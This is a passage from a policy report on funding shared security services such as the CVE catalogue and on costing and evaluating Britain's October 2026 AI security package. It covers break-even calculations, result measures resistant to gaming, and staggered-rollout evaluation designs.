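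The withdrawal worked because customers wanted internet access and would pay for it. Setting an end date for a test of biological dangers would not create customers in the same way, because the people the test protects don't buy tests.

### The CVE catalogue, dependent on one contract

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each known software flaw its own number, so that software makers, security companies and administrators know they are discussing the same one. MITRE, an American non-profit, has run it since 1999, mostly with US government money. More than 400 organisations also number flaws, often in their own products, but the central system depends on one federal contract.

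On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the board of the CVE catalogue of software flaws that its contract to run the catalogue would expire the next day. Security teams around the world had to consider how they would track new flaws without the catalogue, which was growing by about 40,000 entries a year. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment.

Several board members announced a new CVE Foundation to give the programme more varied funding, and the European Union opened its own database in May 2025. In September CISA said the catalogue should stay free and publicly funded, and that the agency would also look for other sources of money. The next deadline, in March 2026, passed without a lapse, but the catalogue still depends mainly on the American government.

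Competition is less helpful for flaw catalogues than it was for NSFNET, because different catalogues may number the same flaw differently, and someone then has to match the lists. Three catalogues mean three pairs of lists to match, and five mean ten. A single catalogue with a backup copy and a second funder would protect users better than several competing ones.

The weakness was the short notice as much as the single funder. A shared service can survive losing its largest funder if it has enough money to last until it finds another:

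reserve = annual budget × largest funder's share × years needed to replace it

If a service costs £20 million a year, gets 40 per cent of that from one funder and would need nine months to replace that funder, it should hold £6 million in reserve to cover the gap. If no funder paid more than 15 per cent, £2.25 million would be enough. Few governments let public bodies build up such reserves, but a funding contract that requires a year's notice gives similar protection.

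### When to hand over, share costs or pay permanently

Whether users should fund a service depends on whether they would pay for it and how their payments would affect it. Internet users were willing to pay, and their payments gave the networks a reason to improve. Large software companies could pay for the CVE catalogue of software flaws, but charging for lookups would shut out the small organisations that most need help. AI developers could easily pay for tests of their own models, but the tester would then have a reason to please them.

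A government can hand a service over to the market when users will cover its full cost, several suppliers can compete, and the people who pay want it done well. It should share the cost when an identifiable group benefits but the service has to stay open to everyone. It should permanently fund any body that judges the companies that would otherwise pay for it, uses state powers or secrets, or mainly protects people who will never be its customers.

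| Service | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tools for companies that use AI | Hand over | The companies suffer if the tool fails, and several firms can sell one |
| Information-sharing centre for AI incidents | Share costs | Members benefit from the warnings, but small ones can't pay much |
| Catalogue of AI flaws | Share costs, with a government guarantee | Everyone needs the same list |
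| Upkeep of open safety software | Share costs | Companies use it, but none wants to maintain it alone |
| Tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities | Pay permanently | Developers would be paying their own examiner |
| Incident response team | Pay permanently | It needs legal powers and has to be ready when nothing is happening |

The category a service belongs in can change. A new monitoring tool may need public money until it has customers, and a market may shrink to one supplier after a government has left it. A government should publish the date of any handover several years ahead, reduce its support in stages and let every supplier bid on the same terms. It should also keep the right to copy the data and software, so that another operator can take over if the chosen one fails. Shared funding would probably suit ARIA's verification toolkit best, since AI developers and security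 companies would both use it.

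## Costing a programme and checking whether it works

The British AI package of October 2026 is a good worked example for costing and evaluating a public programme. Its main figures are public, and many of the bodies it funds are so new that officials can still plan how to check the results.

### What the package pays for

On 24 October HM Treasury announced four security programmes worth £415 million. The Budget four days later contained two more.

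| Programme | £ million | Main kind of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | Defences outside the AI model |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | 120 | Testing, research and technical standards |
| Vulnerability centre | 70 | Defences outside the AI model |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | Defences outside the AI model, including £25 million for new tools |
| **Announced on 24 October** | **415** | |
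| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | Incident response |
| Cyber security for public services | 24 | Defences outside the AI model |
| **Total** | **479** | |

The £40 million for the National Agentic Security Unit appears to be on top of the £415 million. The earlier list doesn't include it, and Professional Security Magazine reports it separately from £154 million for cyber defences. The £154 million matches the sum of the vulnerability centre, the Cyber Shield and the £24 million for hospitals, schools and local authorities reported in Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026). The table leaves out contributions to the biosecurity lab from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are mostly model credits.

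Most of the money seems to be new. techUK says the AI security and cyber funding is new, but that the Budget repackaged existing money for quantum technology. If AISI's extra £120 million covers the same three years as its 2025 settlement, its average annual budget rises from £80 million to £120 million.

The spending period is less clear. HM Treasury gave a three-year period for the AI Economics Institute, which studies AI's effect on jobs and growth, but none for the four security programmes. Its *Budget 2026* (2026) says all the Budget's policies are fully funded over the forecast period, but that doesn't settle how long each programme will last. Spending £479 million would mean about £240 million a year over two years, £160 million over three, or £96 million over five.

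The total should also exclude money already promised. A statement to the UK Parliament put the Government Cyber Action Plan at more than £210 million, and in April the UK government (2026) promised another £90 million over three years for cyber resilience. These programmes will affect some of the same organisations as the new one, which will make it harder to tell what the new money achieved.

### Security and support for British firms

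The rest of the package mostly supports the economy. About £160 million goes to British technology. Sovereign AI, the unit that invests in and buys from British AI firms, gets £140 million, and a chip design academy gets £18 million to £20 million. techUK counts another £128 million for growth, including £60 million for AI projects across government and £30 million for local partnerships. With the Budget's two additions, the package comes to about £765 million, 63 per cent of it for security.

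Some spending could count as either security or support for firms. The Cyber Shield's £25 million challenge fund could be business support because it pays British companies. Sovereign AI's procurement scheme, which received £80 million of the £140 million, covers AI security and assurance alongside health care and other public services. Security spending is between £454 million and £559 million, depending on how these two items are classified. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because neither of the procurement scheme's first two contracts was mainly for safety.

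### What gets the most money, and what gets little

Two-thirds of the £479 million goes to defences outside the AI model, a quarter to AISI and 8 per cent to incident response. That is a sensible balance for a country that doesn't control most frontier developers.

Independent auditors can compete for procurement contracts, but the plan to develop their profession has no budget line of its own. None of the announced budget lines is specifically for maintaining shared software such as PHP. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in October that Britain could use its experience in semiconductor design to develop ways of verifying AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The chip academy may train people who could do that work, but nobody has announced funding for the work itself.

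Some of the larger items may also be too small for their purpose. The biosecurity money includes £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures combined, and a single large vaccine trial can cost more than that.

The protections that UK ministers promised earlier in October also included no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers, according to Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as reported in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

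### A break-even calculation

A break-even calculation shows how much harm a programme has to prevent to cover its cost:

reduction needed = yearly cost / expected yearly loss

Nobody knows the expected yearly loss from AI. Jackson thinks an incident could plausibly cost anywhere from millions to billions of dollars, so the table varies the loss estimate a hundredfold while keeping the programme's yearly cost at £160 million. For scale, the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused £1.9 billion of disruption, according to City AM's *Labour pencils £210m cyber plan to curb escalating attacks*.

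| Expected yearly loss | Number of £2 billion incidents that would cause it | Or yearly chance of a £2 trillion catastrophe | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200 million | One every ten years | 1 in 10,000 | 80% |
| £2 billion | One a year | 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| £20 billion | Ten a year | 1 in 100 | 0.8% |

At the lowest estimate of harm, the package would have to prevent an implausible four-fifths of that harm to justify its cost, but at the highest estimate it would be worth buying even if it prevented only a small fraction.

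A package can also pass this test while one of its parts fails, so each programme needs its own calculation. The National Agentic Security Unit costs about £13 million a year. If rogue agents caused an expected £200 million of damage a year, the unit would have to prevent about 7 per cent of it to cover its cost. The three cyber programmes cost about £51 million a year. In *Spring Statement comment*, Rowe quotes the head of a security company who put the cost of cyberattacks to Britain at £14.7 billion in a year. If that is right, the programmes would have to prevent about 0.35 per cent of it. A low threshold doesn't show that they will reach it, and each prevented attack must be counted only once across the programmes.

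#### Rare catastrophes

Officials can improve the estimate for frequent losses as incidents happen, but the estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened depends almost entirely on a probability that cannot be settled with data. Two people who agree on everything else can reach opposite conclusions if one thinks the yearly chance is 1 in 100 and the other thinks it is 1 in 10,000.

Waiting for results doesn't help much either. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year and a programme halves it. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is then:

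without the programme: 0.99^3 = 97.0%

with the programme: 0.995^3 = 98.5%

Three quiet years are therefore almost as likely without the programme as with it, so ministers who cite them as proof of success are greatly overstating the evidence.

The calculation is more useful for comparing two programmes that address the same catastrophe. Suppose one costs £40 million a year and removes 2 per cent of the risk, while another costs £10 million and removes 1 per cent. The second costs half as much for each percentage point of risk removed, whatever the catastrophe would cost. If the expected loss is £200 million a year, neither is worth buying, and if it is £20 billion, both are. The ranking still depends on the percentages, which are also guesses until somebody tests them.

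Claims about economic growth can distort the result even more than guesses about catastrophe. The Treasury has argued that security will help AI adoption, and Koopman reports that it cited estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to yearly productivity growth. In an economy of roughly £3 trillion, 0.4 per cent is £12 billion. Crediting the security package with just 1 per cent of that would offset three-quarters of its yearly cost. Officials should leave such benefits out until they have evidence that better security led companies to adopt AI.

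### Measures that show results

Governments often report how many flaws they have found or how many people they have trained. These numbers measure activity, and often rise just because a programme has more money. The four measures in the table are closer to what the public is paying for, but a determined manager could manipulate any of them.

| Measure | How someone could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
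| Time from discovering a flaw to installing the fix | Start the clock late, or mark a case as closed without a repair | Count from the first report, and inspect a random sample of machines |
| Share of planted faults that an audit catches | Learn about the faults beforehand, or flag everything as suspicious | Have outsiders plant new faults each time, and count false alarms |
| Time to contain an incident in an exercise | Rehearse the scenario, or declare success early | Give no notice, and let outsiders confirm that every agent has stopped |
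| Share of funded tools still maintained after three years | Publish trivial updates, or fund only safe projects | Have an independent user try each tool on a current AI model |

An average repair time can leave out the worst cases. Suppose a group of hospitals learns of 100 serious flaws, fixes 90 of them in five days each and never fixes the other ten. If it counts only completed repairs, it can report an average repair time of five days. The share of serious flaws still open after two weeks, here 10 per cent, is a better guide to how easily an attacker could get in.

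To test an audit, a developer could let a trusted outsider alter a copy of its systems and records. The outsider might switch off a safety filter, remove a manager's approval from a release file and add an internal model that the company hasn't declared. The auditors would know that a test was possible but not when or where. If they caught 16 of 20 planted faults, they would score 80 per cent, but with so few faults their true detection rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 per cent. A government should therefore combine results from many audits before it ranks audit firms. The test also measures only whether auditors can find the kinds of problem that somebody thought to plant.

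If an exercise scores response teams only on speed, they have a reason to switch off everything, including hospital systems that the agents never reached. The organisers should also count unnecessary shutdowns.

Tool survival also needs interpretation, because a developer may reasonably abandon a monitoring tool that a better one has replaced. A funder that punishes every abandoned project will end up with cautious applicants. The count should cover every funded tool and record the reason for each abandonment.

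### Finding out what the money caused

Even a real improvement may have a cause other than the programme. Hospitals might repair their systems faster because of a new vulnerability centre, or because the PHP emergency frightened them. To tell which, officials need to compare them with similar organisations that didn't get the help, and they have to arrange that comparison before they spend the money.

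They also need a baseline. For government departments, it should be the eight days they now take to fix known weaknesses, because the improvement from 50 days came before the new centre. Hospitals, water companies and power networks need separate baselines.

#### Staggered rollout

The centre probably can't help every organisation at once, and that makes a fair comparison possible. Officials could divide eligible organisations into groups and draw lots for the order in which they join. Suppose the first groups cut their average repair time from 60 days to 30, while those still waiting cut theirs from 60 to 45. The effect of the centre is the difference between the two improvements:

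(60 − 30) − (60 − 45) = 15 days

A simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the centre with 30 days, twice its real effect.

If the centre can take only 20 organisations a month, most will have to wait with or without an experiment, and a lottery is at least as fair as a queue. Some people will still object to leaving hospitals unprotected for the sake of an experiment, so officials could admit the most exposed organisations immediately and leave them out of the comparison. They should also warn everyone about emergencies.

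The centre may also help hospitals that are still on the waiting list, for example by persuading a shared software supplier to fix a flaw. The comparison will then understate what the centre achieved. Officials can reduce this problem by putting organisations that share suppliers in the same group.

#### Applicants near the funding line

The Cyber Shield's challenge fund could use the method that Howell applied to American small-business grants, which compares firms just above the funding cutoff with firms just below it. Officials would have to score every applicant before deciding how many to fund, keep the scores, and track the rejected firms for at least three years. Rejected firms have little reason to answer surveys, so the application form should ask applicants to consent to being surveyed, and the fund should pay rejected firms a small fee for their time.

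The fund would support too few firms for researchers to reliably detect anything but a large effect. If awards averaged £500,000, the £25 million would pay for 50 firms, of which perhaps 15 would score just above the funding cutoff. Suppose 40 per cent of the near-losers had a tool in use after three years. With 15 firms on each side, a standard statistical test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if about 87 per cent of the near-winners did. With 150 firms on each side, 56 per cent would be enough. Using the same scoring rules in the procurement scheme and in later rounds would let researchers combine the results.

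#### Institutions that can't have a comparison group

Officials can measure what AISI adds even though Britain has no similar body to compare it with. Before AISI reports on a model, the developer could give a third party a sealed list of the flaws it already knows about. Any serious flaw that appears only in AISI's report is one the developer had missed. AISI would then record whether the developer fixed it before release. The developer might pad its list with vague suspicions, so an entry should count only if it includes enough detail for someone else to reproduce the flaw.

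Disease surveillance allows a similar test. Officials could add harmless genetic markers to a few wastewater samples without telling the laboratories, then measure how long a warning takes to reach someone who can act on it.

All this costs little compared with the programmes. Setting aside 2 per cent of the £479 million would provide almost £10 million, which an outside team should control.

### When to expand, change or end a programme

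Ministers find it easier to agree on what would count as failure before a programme has staff, supporters and a building. The table lists failure conditions they could publish at the start.

| Programme | Expand if | Change if | End if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability centre | Organisations it helps repair serious flaws at least a quarter faster than those still waiting | It finds flaws that owners don't fix, in which case money should move from scanning to repairs | It makes no measurable difference after two years |
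| Cyber Shield challenge fund | Winners' tools reach users more often than near-losers' tools | The tools work but nobody buys them, in which case money should move to first orders | Near-losers do just as well without an award |
| AISI's testing | Developers fix serious flaws that they had missed | Developers ignore its findings, in which case it needs authority before more staff | Other independent testers reliably find the same flaws for less |
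| National Agentic Security Unit | It meets its targets but has more incidents than it can handle | It misses its targets in two exercises running | Another public body does the job better in the same exercises |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | Partners take its candidate medicines into trials | Promising designs wait for trial money, in which case funds should move to trials | Existing laboratories achieve the same for less |

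A bad result under the unit's rule should usually lead to changes in the unit before closure. Suppose a good team meets its targets in 80 per cent of exercises and a weak team in 40 per cent. Over six exercises, the weak team has an 81 per cent chance of failing twice in a row at some point, but the good team also has a 16 per cent chance of doing so through bad luck. Automatic closure would therefore be a mistake. A new manager, different equipment or a clearer legal power would be a better first response. If the unit still failed after one serious attempt to fix it, the case for closing it would be much stronger.

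A lack of incidents may justify shrinking the unit if it still meets its targets in exercises, but does not justify closing it.

In the *Budget 2026 speech* (2026), the chancellor, John Healey, confirmed a Spending Review for 2027. Many of the new bodies will then be less than a year old, and it will be too soon to judge their results. Ministers could instead check whether each body has recorded its baselines, hired the people it needs and signed agreements with developers. They should release later money only if it has, and leave decisions based on results until the second or third year. The new cyber tools also need a published start date so that people can tell whether they are late.

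Rules made in 2026 will sometimes be wrong by 2028. A new kind of attack could make a failing programme suddenly valuable, and a better commercial product could make a successful one unnecessary. The law may also change. Ministers plan to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, according to Koopman. If software suppliers had to pay for the damage their flaws caused, they might do much of the vulnerability centre's work themselves. Ministers therefore need the power to override the published conditions. They should have to explain each override publicly and set a new review date, because otherwise they could keep a programme that had failed every test just to avoid the embarrassment of closing it.
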